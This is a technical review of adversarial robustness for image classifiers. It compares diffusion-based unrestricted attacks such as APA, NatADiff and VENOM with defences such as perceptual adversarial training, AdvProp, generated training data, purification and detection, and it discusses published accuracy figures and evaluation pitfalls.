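A developer who trains on generated adversarial images must choose an attack to generate them, but an attacker can use a different one. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) designed a training method for this situation in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, so their method is a fair benchmark for the generative methods. It protects against several kinds of unseen attack but considerably reduces accuracy on clean images, and they did not test it against generative attacks. Most of the evidence on diffusion-based attacks comes from classifiers trained on small pixel changes, which these attacks often fool.

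### A distance that follows human perception

A cap on pixel change is a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change many colour values a lot, yet the picture looks almost the same. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the pixel norm with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a measure that compares a neural network's responses to two pictures.

To compute it, a developer runs both pictures through the network and records the activations at every layer. The calculation scales the activations at each position to length 1, then divides them by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate. The results from all layers form one long list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and the distance is

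$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

Perceptual adversarial training is the usual min-max problem with this distance in place of the pixel norm:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x',x)\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The inner problem is harder than for PGD because there is no simple way to pull a picture back inside a limit defined by a neural network. The attack therefore maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty, $\lambda \max(0, d(x',x)-\varepsilon)$, which is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. For testing, the attack tries several values of $\lambda$ and corrects any picture that ends up too far away. The training version skips both steps, so training takes little longer than with PGD, but some training pictures exceed the limit. The network that measures the distance can be the classifier itself or a separate one, for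 which the experiments used AlexNet, an older image classifier.

Laidlaw and colleagues also checked the distance against human judgement. Online workers saw two pictures for one second each and said whether the pictures were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers, covering seven attacks at three strengths. The AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed each attack. For ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class, the researchers used these answers to choose attack strengths that were about equally noticeable.

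### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

The tables give accuracy for ResNet-50 networks. The "All" column gives the share of pictures that a network labels correctly under every attack to the left of that column. The perceptual attack is the full version of the one used in perceptual training, and the two perceptually trained networks were not trained on any other attack in the tables.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Spatial | Recolouring | All | Perceptual |
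|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_2$ attack | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

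| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Spatial | Recolouring | JPEG | All | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_2$ attack | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 56.6% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
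| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 55.9% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Perceptual training lowered clean accuracy by 12 or 23 points on CIFAR-10 and by 13 or 17 on ImageNet-100, depending on the version. On ImageNet-100, $\ell_2$ training gave the same clean accuracy as the AlexNet version but only half its accuracy under all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a network on all four narrow attacks, using the most effective one for each image. This network took about four times as long to train and reached 21.4% accuracy under all four attacks, about the same as the own-distance network, which was trained on none of them.

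The published averages over unseen attacks overstate the advantage of perceptual training over $\ell_2$ training. On ImageNet-100, average accuracy is 46.4% for perceptual training with distances computed by the network itself and 31.5% for $\ell_2$ training. But the average for the $\ell_2$ network includes the perceptual attack, which reduced its accuracy to almost zero. On the four attacks that neither network had trained on, the averages are 48.6% and 39.2%, so the lead is 9 points instead of 15.

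No network exceeded 10% accuracy under the full perceptual attack. The set of changes that people barely notice is so large that a thorough search still finds one that causes an error for nearly every picture. The method gives useful protection against attacks that search a small part of that set, but the training objective is meant to cover all of it.

### Generated pictures and the perceptual limit

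LPIPS compares activations position by position, so an image in which the corgi has turned its head or moved to another lawn is far from the original, although its label is the same. Laidlaw and colleagues explicitly limited their method to changes that people can't see and left out unrestricted adversarial examples. A concept-based image lies well outside that limit, and it has no single original to measure its distance from.

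The only indirect test is the LSUN experiment of Poursaeed and colleagues. In it, perceptual training protected against the StyleGAN attack better than training on any other unrelated attack, but far less well than training on the StyleGAN attack itself. Perceptual training may protect against some attacks that use a diffusion model to edit a photograph, because these stay closer to the original, but the experiments on those attacks used other robust networks.

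### Diffusion attacks that edit a photograph

A diffusion model can also run in reverse, turning a photograph into the noise from which the model would redraw it. ACA (adversarial content attack) adjusts that noise until the redrawn picture fools a classifier. DiffAttack adjusts it in a similar way but is constrained to keep the picture close to the original. DiffPGD adds adversarial noise to the pixels, then passes the picture through the diffusion model.

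Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, found that slight changes to the starting noise could change the whole scene. Their attack, APA, therefore first fine-tunes a small set of added weights on the photograph so that the diffusion model keeps drawing the same scene. It then adjusts the noise to raise the classifier's loss. The APA-SG version approximates the gradient through the denoising steps, while the APA-GC version calculates it in full.

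The attacks used the gradients of ViT-B, an ordinary vision transformer, to alter 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which were then shown to other networks, so every attack in the table below is a transfer attack. Three of the networks had undergone ensemble adversarial training, an older method that adds pixel attacks built against several other networks to the training data. The last column is for a vision transformer with more recent adversarial training. Any wrong label counts as a success, including one the network had already given to the original photograph, so the first row shows each network's error without an attack for comparison.

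| Attack | Inception-v3, ordinary | Inception-v3, ensemble of 3 | Inception-v3, ensemble of 4 | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble | Robust ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.8% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| DiffPGD, with momentum | 40.9% | 32.1% | 32.9% | 28.1% | 19.7% |
| ACA | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.2% | 53.6% | 51.1% |
| APA-SG | 67.6% | 66.8% | 67.4% | 63.1% | 45.6% |
| APA-GC | 74.8% | 72.5% | 73.6% | 71.4% | 42.1% |

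Ensemble training made almost no difference against ACA and APA. If each Inception-v3 still mislabelled under attack the photographs it had already got wrong, ACA fooled both the ordinary network and the one trained on an ensemble of three on 57% of the photographs each had labelled correctly. The training helped somewhat against DiffPGD, which begins with the kind of pixel noise these networks had trained on.

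The robust transformer did better. With the same correction, APA-GC fooled it on 37% of the photographs it had labelled correctly, compared with 72% for Swin-B, an ordinary transformer. DiffPGD fooled the robust transformer on 12% and Swin-B on 40%. The gap was smaller for ACA, which fooled the robust transformer on 47% and Swin-B on 54%. Jiang and colleagues say ACA disrupts the structure of the picture more than their own attack does. Training on small pixel changes seems to help less against attacks that change the photograph more.

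The robust transformer was also worse than Swin-B against some simple attacks. SAE, which only shifts hue and saturation, made the robust transformer misclassify 38.9% of pictures and Swin-B 19.9%. Swin-B's error on unattacked photographs was only five points lower, too little to explain the 19-point gap.

APA's redrawing does not by itself explain the errors. When Jiang and colleagues redrew the photographs without attacking them, the average error across their test networks rose from 6.8% to 7.6%. Few other attack papers include this control.

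### Diffusion attacks that start from noise

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) generates new pictures instead of editing photographs. The attack steers the diffusion model with two descriptions, one of the true class ("tiger") and one that adds the wrong class ("toilet paper and tiger"). A weight $\mu$ sets the influence of the combined description. The attack also adjusts the picture using the classifier's gradient, averaged over several transformed copies such as crops and rotations. Faint adversarial patterns mostly cancel out in that average, so the adjustment tends to add visible features of the wrong class.

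The NatADiff experiments used 2,000 images per setting and included DiffAttack and ACA for comparison. The next table shows how often images built against an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other networks. "Classifier guidance" is a simpler attack, based on AdvDiff, that uses the gradient without the combined description. Both classifier guidance and NatADiff targeted random wrong labels except where stated.

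| Attack | Inception-v3, ordinary | Inception, adversarially trained | ResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 7.6% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| PGD | 11.8% | 8.1% | 4.9% |
| DiffAttack | 47.1% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| ACA | 53.3% | 53.1% | 49.8% |
| Classifier guidance | 35.0% | 33.5% | 31.4% |
| NatADiff | 60.1% | 58.9% | 55.3% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong label | 68.3% | 66.8% | 65.3% |

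Adversarial training again gave little protection, as the figures for the ordinary and adversarially trained Inception networks differ by no more than four points for any attack. However, classifier guidance and NatADiff don't start from photographs, so the right baseline for them would be the error on unattacked pictures from the same diffusion model, rather than the first row.

Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, measured how often a classifier mislabels generated pictures without an attack. Their own attack also works from text prompts. They removed every label for which an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified a generated picture, which left 466 of ImageNet's 1,000. The network still mislabelled 28% of unattacked pictures, compared with 60% without the filter. The 31% to 35% success rate for classifier guidance could therefore consist largely of errors that a classifier would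 make on generated pictures even without an attack.

VENOM applies the classifier's gradient during denoising, stops once the picture fools the classifier, and starts again if later steps undo the effect. Its pictures fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 it was attacking 99.2% of the time, and the same pictures fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 34.7% of the time. Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on unattacked pictures, so this one probably mislabels more than 28% of generated pictures without any attack, and VENOM may have added very few errors.

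When Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues edited photographs instead, VENOM succeeded against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 37.9% of the time, AdvDiff 33.1% and DiffAttack 47.0%. A version of VENOM that accepted any wrong label succeeded 53.3% of the time. Their tables omit this network's error rate on the unattacked photographs, so we again don't know how many of the errors the attacks caused.

### Low transfer can hide a vulnerable network

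A network that resists images built against another network may still be easy to attack directly. In the experiments of Collins and colleagues, PGD images built against ResNet-50 fooled an undefended Inception-v3 in 11.8% of cases, only four percentage points above its error on clean photographs. PGD run directly on Inception-v3 succeeded in 99.7% of cases. Images that the concept-based attack built for one network almost never produced the chosen label on another, but the attack still succeeded in 94.23% of direct attempts on an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

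The attack's design also affects how well it transfers. A benchmark of transfer attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), reports that DiffAttack prioritises making changes hard to see, which lowers its success on other networks, especially convolutional ones. A low success rate for DiffAttack may therefore be due more to the attack's design than to the defence.

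High transfer rates are more informative than low ones because, for valid pictures, a transfer rate is roughly a lower bound on a network's vulnerability. If pictures built against ViT-B fool an ensemble-trained network 70% of the time, an attacker with access to that network's gradients should do at least as well. The robust transformer's 42.1% under APA-GC could be much higher under a direct attack.

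### Pictures in which the wrong label is right

Adding features of the target class to an image effectively fools many networks at once, but adding too many makes the target label correct. Collins and colleagues varied the weight $\mu$ in NatADiff from 0 to 0.5. The attack's success rate against the adversarially trained ResNet rose from 48.7% to 68.0%, but at high values of $\mu$ some images contained both objects and others only the target. They chose 0.2, where they saw neither problem when they inspected the images by hand.

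The version that targets a similar class has a milder form of the same problem. It targets the wrong label whose name is closest in meaning to the correct one, often another dog breed on ImageNet. A picture halfway between two breeds may not have a single correct label, and few people could choose one. This version had the highest transfer rates in the table.

If 30% of the pictures in a test really show the target class, even a perfect classifier will be counted as failing on those pictures, so no defence can bring the attack's success rate below 30% by classifying more accurately.

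Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the rival attacks' high transfer to invalid pictures. They judged nearly half the pictures that SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser generated from noise to be invalid. SD-NAE fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in 53.4% of cases, almost as often as the ordinary network it was built against (55.2%), as one would expect if many of the pictures no longer showed the right object. They conclude that, without people to filter the pictures, only the white-box rate (how often an attack fools the network it was built against) is reliable. But a picture that has turned into the target class also counts as fooling that network, so invalid pictures can inflate white-box rates too.

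Human studies have not yet established how common the problem is. The study by Fazlija and colleagues included DiffAttack and ACA, but its participants rated how modified each picture looked rather than identifying what it showed.

### Success rates from different papers

Even the same attack gets different success rates in different papers. *NatADiff*, by Collins and colleagues, and *VENOM*, by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, both report results for DiffAttack run against ResNet-50 on the same collection of photographs and tested on Inception-v3. The success rate was 47.1% in *NatADiff* and 70.8% in *VENOM*, a gap larger than most of those between different attacks within a single table. For ACA under the same conditions, Collins and colleagues report 53.3% and Jiang and colleagues 61.6%. The differences may be partly because the papers used different copies of the networks. Inception-v3 mislabelled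 7.6% of clean photographs in one paper and 4.8% in the other.

Papers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. The concept-based attack has to produce one chosen label out of 1,000, whereas the APA and NatADiff figures count any wrong label. Some papers include images that the network already misclassified before the attack. Fazlija and colleagues propose a definition that excludes these images, because otherwise an attacker could claim a success by leaving the image unchanged.

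The published success rate also depends on the number of attempts. NatADiff makes up to five attempts at each picture and strengthens the gradient push after each failure. If each attempt succeeded half the time, independently of the others, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. A robust network that halved the success rate of each attempt to 25% would still be fooled 76% of the time, so the published rate would make its protection look small.

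Finally, attacks differ in how much they may change the picture. *AdvAD* (2025), which proposes an attack with barely visible changes, excludes unrestricted attacks from its tests against defences on the grounds that robustness and transfer are comparable only when the permitted changes are similar in size. That is a sensible rule for comparing attacks, but a defence has to deal with both small and large changes, and these tests don't show developers how the two compare.

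### The missing pairwise test

To test whether robustness carries over to other generative attacks, developers could train one network on each of several attacks, then attack every network directly with every attack. Published results cover little more than the cases where the same attack is used in training and testing. PUAT is an exception because it was tested against GAN attacks other than the one used in its training, but on CIFAR-100 a method that trained on no generated images did as well.

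Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built such a grid with 48 networks trained on eight attacks at various strengths, including pixel attacks, warping, fog and snow. They left out attacks that depend on a generative model, which they considered fragile or limited to simple kinds of picture. Diffusion models have since removed much of that objection.

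Their scoring method would be useful for generative attacks too. Raw accuracy makes a weak attack look like a strong defence, so they divided each network's accuracy by the best accuracy that training on the attack itself could achieve, in both cases summed over six attack strengths:

$$\text{score}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy under } A \text{ at strength } k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from training on } A}.$$

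A score of 50 means that a network is half as accurate as it could have been if its developers had known which attack to expect.

Stronger training on one attack can reduce protection against others. On ImageNet-100, raising the perturbation cap in $\ell_\infty$ training from 8/255 to 32/255 raised the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 82.6 to 88.1, but the average score on six unseen attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8, and clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 70.8%. If generative attacks behave the same way, a developer who keeps strengthening training against one of them will lose both clean accuracy and protection against unseen attacks.

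No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the test with generative attacks. The closest in design is *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which trains a detector on one of eight attacks and tests it on all eight. Detecting whether a picture has been attacked is easier than labelling it correctly. The detector trained on FGSM, a one-step pixel attack, averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks, but several of these are close variants of FGSM, so this is weak evidence that it generalizes. On TIPIM, the attack that differed most, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) was 84.4%.

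A generative version of the grid should include attacks that work in different ways, such as small steps through StyleGAN, APA's edits to photographs, VENOM, NatADiff and the concept-based attack. Several of these use Stable Diffusion, so at least one should use another generator, because otherwise a network might score well by adapting to the look of one model's pictures. For the same reason, the grid needs a row for a network trained on unattacked generated pictures, along with rows for ordinary and perceptual training. Every network should start from the same weights and see the same number of ordinary photographs, and each attack should get the same number of attempts. People would have to check the labels of the test pictures, and each row should include clean accuracy.

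The amount of computing needed is manageable. Testing five attacks on eight networks gives 40 combinations, which require 40,000 test pictures at 1,000 each. Training sets of 10,000 pictures for each attack add 50,000. NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per picture on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. If every attack were that slow, generating all 90,000 pictures would take about 2,600 GPU-hours, or eleven days on ten cards. Refreshing the training pictures as the networks change would multiply the GPU time spent generating them.

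The attacks probably have something in common that a classifier can learn. NatADiff and ACA make visible changes that fool many networks, so training on one may well help against the other. VENOM and the concept-based attack seem to rely more on patterns specific to one network's weights, so training on either is less likely to protect against other attacks.

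## Ways to reduce or avoid the loss of clean accuracy

Developers can recover much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, chiefly by adding millions of ordinary generated images to the training set. They can also leave the classifier unchanged and clean or filter its input images. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from norm-bounded attacks. The main exception is cleaning, known as purification, but even with the best purifier tested so far, the classifier mislabels more than half of the images from one diffusion attack.

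### Separate normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network on a common scale. During training, such a layer takes each feature, subtracts its average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. This works less well when the batch mixes clean and adversarial images. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In a half-and-half batch, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so after normalisation the clean images average −0.71 and the adversarial ones +0.71. Neither group is centred on zero, and the next layer applies the same weights to both.

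Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, blamed this mismatch for much of the lost accuracy. Their method, AdvProp, uses PGD to make an adversarial copy of each clean batch. The two batches go through the same network and share all its weights except those in the normalisation layers, which are separate for each batch. AdvProp adds the two losses and updates the weights. After training, developers discard the adversarial normalisation layers and use the clean ones for every picture.

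On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. A ResNet-50 reached 76.7% with ordinary training. Conventional adversarial training lowered that by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4.

The separate statistics explain only part of these gains. Conventional adversarial training also raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy, to 85.1%, only 0.1 points below the result with AdvProp. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the large network and the weak attack, which had a cap of 4/255, compared with 16/255 in earlier experiments that found a loss. For the smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, AdvProp raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.6% with a cap of 1/255, but lowered it to 77.1% with a cap of 4/255. Concept-based images differ from existing photographs by far more than any of these caps allows, so separate statistics might matter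 more for them, or might not be enough.

Xie and colleagues trained only on small pixel changes and did not report accuracy under attack. A deployed network can't identify adversarial pictures, so an attacker's picture also passes through the clean normalisation layers, and any protection that depends on the discarded layers is lost. In Poursaeed and colleagues' LSUN experiment, an AdvProp network had only 7.8% accuracy under the StyleGAN attack.

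Developers could give generated adversarial images their own set of normalisation statistics, a method called AdvProp. Xie and colleagues did this for pictures altered by rotation, shearing and similar changes, and EfficientNet-B0's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9%. The method doesn't carry over directly to most vision transformers, which normalise each picture separately. With five attack steps, it also takes about seven times as much computation per batch as ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting AdvProp to 15 passes through the data, to match an ordinary training budget, severely reduced accuracy, to 66.8%.

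### Millions of ordinary generated images

If adversarial training loses accuracy because it needs more data, a diffusion model can generate that data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set to generate up to 50 million new images. They then ran adversarial training with norm-bounded attacks, using batches that were 20% to 30% real images and the rest generated.

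Their largest network reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a cap of 8/255. The previous best without outside data was 88.74% and 66.11%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 63.56% to 75.22% and robust accuracy from 34.64% to 42.67%. These were records in 2023, and later methods have passed them.

The next table shows the effect of quantity in a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Training took equally long in every row.

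| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

These figures come from the best points in training, which favors the network trained without generated images. Its robust accuracy had dropped to 45.29% by the end of training, a clear sign of overfitting. The drop disappeared with 500,000 or more generated images, which is good evidence that a shortage of data causes much of the loss.

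Image quality mattered too, but even poor images helped. When Zekai Wang and colleagues ran the diffusion model for only five denoising steps, the images were poor (an FID of 35.5, compared with 1.8 after 20 steps). Training with a million of them still gave 88.92% clean accuracy and 57.78% robust accuracy, better than training without generated images.

The one-million set was also unusually easy to classify. Zekai Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier scored highest in each class. This is the opposite of an adversarial search, which looks for images the classifier gets wrong. The images become difficult only through the pixel attack applied afterward.

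The adversarially trained network still has lower clean accuracy than a conventional one, which reaches 94.78% on CIFAR-10 without any generated pictures and might improve with 50 million of them. To measure the remaining loss fairly, researchers would need to train both networks on the same pictures.

### Learning from a diffusion model's features

Huang and colleagues got more out of the diffusion model by using its internal activations as well as its pictures. During training, the classifier receives an attacked picture $x'$, and a frozen diffusion model receives the clean original with a little noise added. The training loss is

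$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\, \mathrm{sim}\big(g(h_{\text{cls}}(x')),\, h_{\text{diff}}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $h_{\text{cls}}$ and $h_{\text{diff}}$ are the two models' activations, and $g$ is a small network that translates between them. The second part rewards the classifier for representing the attacked picture much as the diffusion model represents the original.

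The table gives ImageNet results for two networks that had already learned general visual features from other data. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations capped at 4/255.

| Adversarial training | ConvNeXt-B, clean | ConvNeXt-B, robust | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.91% | 49.40% | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| With diffusion features | 74.53% | 51.77% | 76.23% | 52.95% |
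| With 4 million generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| With both | 76.30% | 56.42% | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Generated images improved robust accuracy more than diffusion features did, but the features improved clean accuracy slightly more, at least in the transformer. Using the features added 13% to training time on ImageNet and 4% on CIFAR-10.

The gain seems to depend on the diffusion model having learned to generate pictures. In one CIFAR-10 test, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model's features with those of a classifier trained on equally noisy pictures. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% that the network reached with generated images alone.

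A vision transformer trained with both methods reached 95.13% clean accuracy and 72.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than the conventional network's 94.78%, although the two have different designs. On ImageNet, the loss of clean accuracy is still large, since EfficientNet-B7 already reached 84.5% with ordinary training in 2019.

Both groups tested their own networks only against norm-bounded attacks. The PUAT experiments tested a version of the generated-image method against generated attacks on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy was less than half the 68.1% that Zekai Wang and colleagues reported with a million generated images, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method can perform. It is not obvious why training on more ordinary images would protect against a search for new adversarial ones. But adding them to training on concept-based images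 could still offset a loss of clean accuracy.

### Separate learners with averaged weights

AdvProp separates only the normalisation layers. In *Generalist++*, Yisen Wang and colleagues separate the whole network for part of the training. One copy trains on ordinary pictures and another on PGD pictures, each with its own learning rate and other settings. After every update, the method blends the two sets of weights into a third, called the global learner:

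$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big[\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\big].$$

The two copies train independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs (passes through the data). After that, both restart from the global learner's weights every few epochs. Developers deploy only the global learner, which is the same size as an ordinary network.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network, because the same feature may be stored in different places in each. Restarting the learners from shared weights keeps them similar enough to average. In a version with three learners, restarting every five epochs worked best. Restarting every epoch left the learners too little time to specialise and lowered clean accuracy, while restarting every seven epochs made them harder to combine.

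The table compares the two-learner version with standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations capped at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network and collection | Standard, clean | Standard, robust | Generalist++, clean | Generalist++, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.32% | 44.37% | 89.09% | 46.07% |
| WRN-32-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.32% | 46.11% | 91.03% | 52.91% |
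| WRN-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 57.74% | 25.64% | 66.66% | 26.86% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.02% | 34.96% | 65.48% | 35.88% |
| WRN-50-2, ImageNet | 68.46% | 38.14% | 68.92% | 39.60% |

On CIFAR-10, splitting the tasks also worked better than training one ResNet-18 on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial losses, where the single network reached 87.34% clean and 40.06% robust accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from the running average of the weights, which can help adversarial training by itself. A comparison with a single adversarially trained network that uses the same averaging would show how much.

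Generalist++ has a small benefit on ImageNet. If an ordinary ResNet-50 has about 76.7% clean accuracy, standard adversarial training lowers it by nearly 13 points, and Generalist++ recovers 1.5 of them. Yisen Wang and colleagues also doubled the number of epochs for ImageNet, so longer training could account for part of the improvement.

The paper tests the method on norm-bounded attacks and on natural corruptions such as blur, but not on generated adversarial images. In the three-learner version, adding a learner for $\ell_2$ attacks gave ResNet-18 63.40% accuracy under those attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.99% for standard training, and clean accuracy was still 88.03%. Developers could try to include generated images by replacing that learner with one trained on concept-based images. However, the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ tasks are closely related, and weights trained on a less similar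 task might drift too far apart to average.

### Purifying the picture before classification

Purification leaves the classifier's weights alone. In the basic version, called DiffPure, the defender adds random noise to the incoming picture and has a diffusion model remove it:

$$x_{t} = \sqrt{\sigma_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\sigma_t}\;\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the random noise, and a smaller $\sigma_t$ means more noise. The noise masks a small adversarial pattern, and the diffusion model redraws the fine detail without it. Too much noise also destroys the object in the picture, so the defender must trade clean accuracy against protection. MimicDiffusion, a later method, starts from pure noise and uses the incoming picture only as a guide.

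In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the noise with a blur. For ImageNet, the blur changes each pixel to the average of the other pixels in the three-by-five block around it. A diffusion model trained to sharpen low-quality pictures then restores the detail in 15 steps. The tests include the AdvDiff attack, which lead author Xuelong Dai also designed.

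The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet when each purifier processes the images first. The "generated" column gives its accuracy on unattacked images from the diffusion model that AdvDiff uses.

| Purifier | Clean photographs | Generated, unattacked | AdvDiff | DiffAttack | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 68.22% | 91.48% | 24.82% | 59.15% | 13.3 |
| MimicDiffusion | 66.92% | 92.54% | 25.35% | 60.17% | 146.1 |
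| Blur and sharpen | 75.28% | 97.83% | 42.21% | 65.51% | 1.1 |

Dai and colleagues do not list the classifier's accuracy without a purifier. If it was close to the 76.7% that Xie and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50, their method lowers clean accuracy by between one and two points, and the two older methods lower it by eight to ten. The strength of the blur matters, since averaging over a seven-by-seven block lowered clean accuracy to 68.31% without improving robust accuracy.

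Purification worked well against DiffAttack, which edits a photograph but stays close to the original, and much less well against AdvDiff, which generates a new image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AdvDiff was 34% with the new method and 22% to 27% with older ones. Fine-tuning the sharpening model raised the new method's accuracy to 38% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that protection against unrestricted attacks is still weaker than protection against pixel attacks.

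A purifier makes a picture more like the images its diffusion model learned to produce, but a picture generated by a similar model already resembles those images. Dai and colleagues suggest their method did better because a sharpening model works differently from the attacker's model, and because the blur weakens what the attack added.

Concept-based images may be somewhat easier to purify, because a blur could disrupt the victim-specific patterns they seem to rely on. NatADiff images would be harder, since they contain visible features of the wrong class that survive cropping and rotation. These tests included neither attack.

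### Attackers who know about the purifier

Purifiers often look stronger than they are because the attacker in the test ignores them or cannot handle their randomness. On CIFAR-10, a network protected by DiffPure had 71.03% accuracy under AutoAttack but 46.84% under a PGD attack that averages its gradients over many random runs. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness at test time, because attacks designed for such defences often break them.

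The blur-and-sharpen method scored 66.87% on ImageNet under the averaged attack with a cap of 4/255, compared with 38.71% for DiffPure. But the attack calculated gradients only through the sharpening model, because the code for the blur blocks them. Dai and colleagues count this blocking as a strength of the defence, but it is a weak one because an attacker can easily rewrite the blur, a fixed average of neighbouring pixels, in a form that passes gradients. The true robust accuracy could therefore be much lower.

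The same caution applies to the 42% under AdvDiff. If those images were made to fool only the classifier, an attacker who also targets the purifier may succeed more often.

Purification also moves computation from training to use. A service that classifies a million pictures a day would need about 13 graphics cards running constantly for the blur-and-sharpen method, and more than 150 for DiffPure. That is far less computation than generating concept-based images for all of ImageNet, but it continues as long as the service runs.

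### Detecting generated images

The other defence that *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* proposes is to detect and refuse AI-generated images. Clean accuracy then falls only when the detector wrongly flags a photograph. If it flags 1% of photographs, clean accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

That error rate has to hold for pictures unlike those the detector was trained on. The attack detector in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders* did worse on the attack least like the one it was trained on, and a detector of generated pictures could similarly do worse on pictures from new generators.

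On many platforms, the bigger problem is that legitimate users upload generated pictures too. Suppose an online marketplace that uses a classifier to find banned firearms receives a million pictures a day, including 50,000 that honest sellers made with generative tools and 50 attacks. A detector that catches 90% of generated pictures and flags 1% of photographs would flag 45 attacks, 45,000 honest generated pictures and about 9,500 photographs, so only about one flagged picture in 1,200 would be an attack.

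Even a perfect detector of generated pictures would hardly help. It would flag all 50 attacks and all 50,000 legitimate generated pictures, so only one flagged picture in 1,001 would be an attack. The marketplace would have to refuse 5% of its legitimate uploads or pay people to review them. Detecting generated pictures is the wrong test when most of them are harmless. It works better where no generated picture is acceptable, such as in passport applications.

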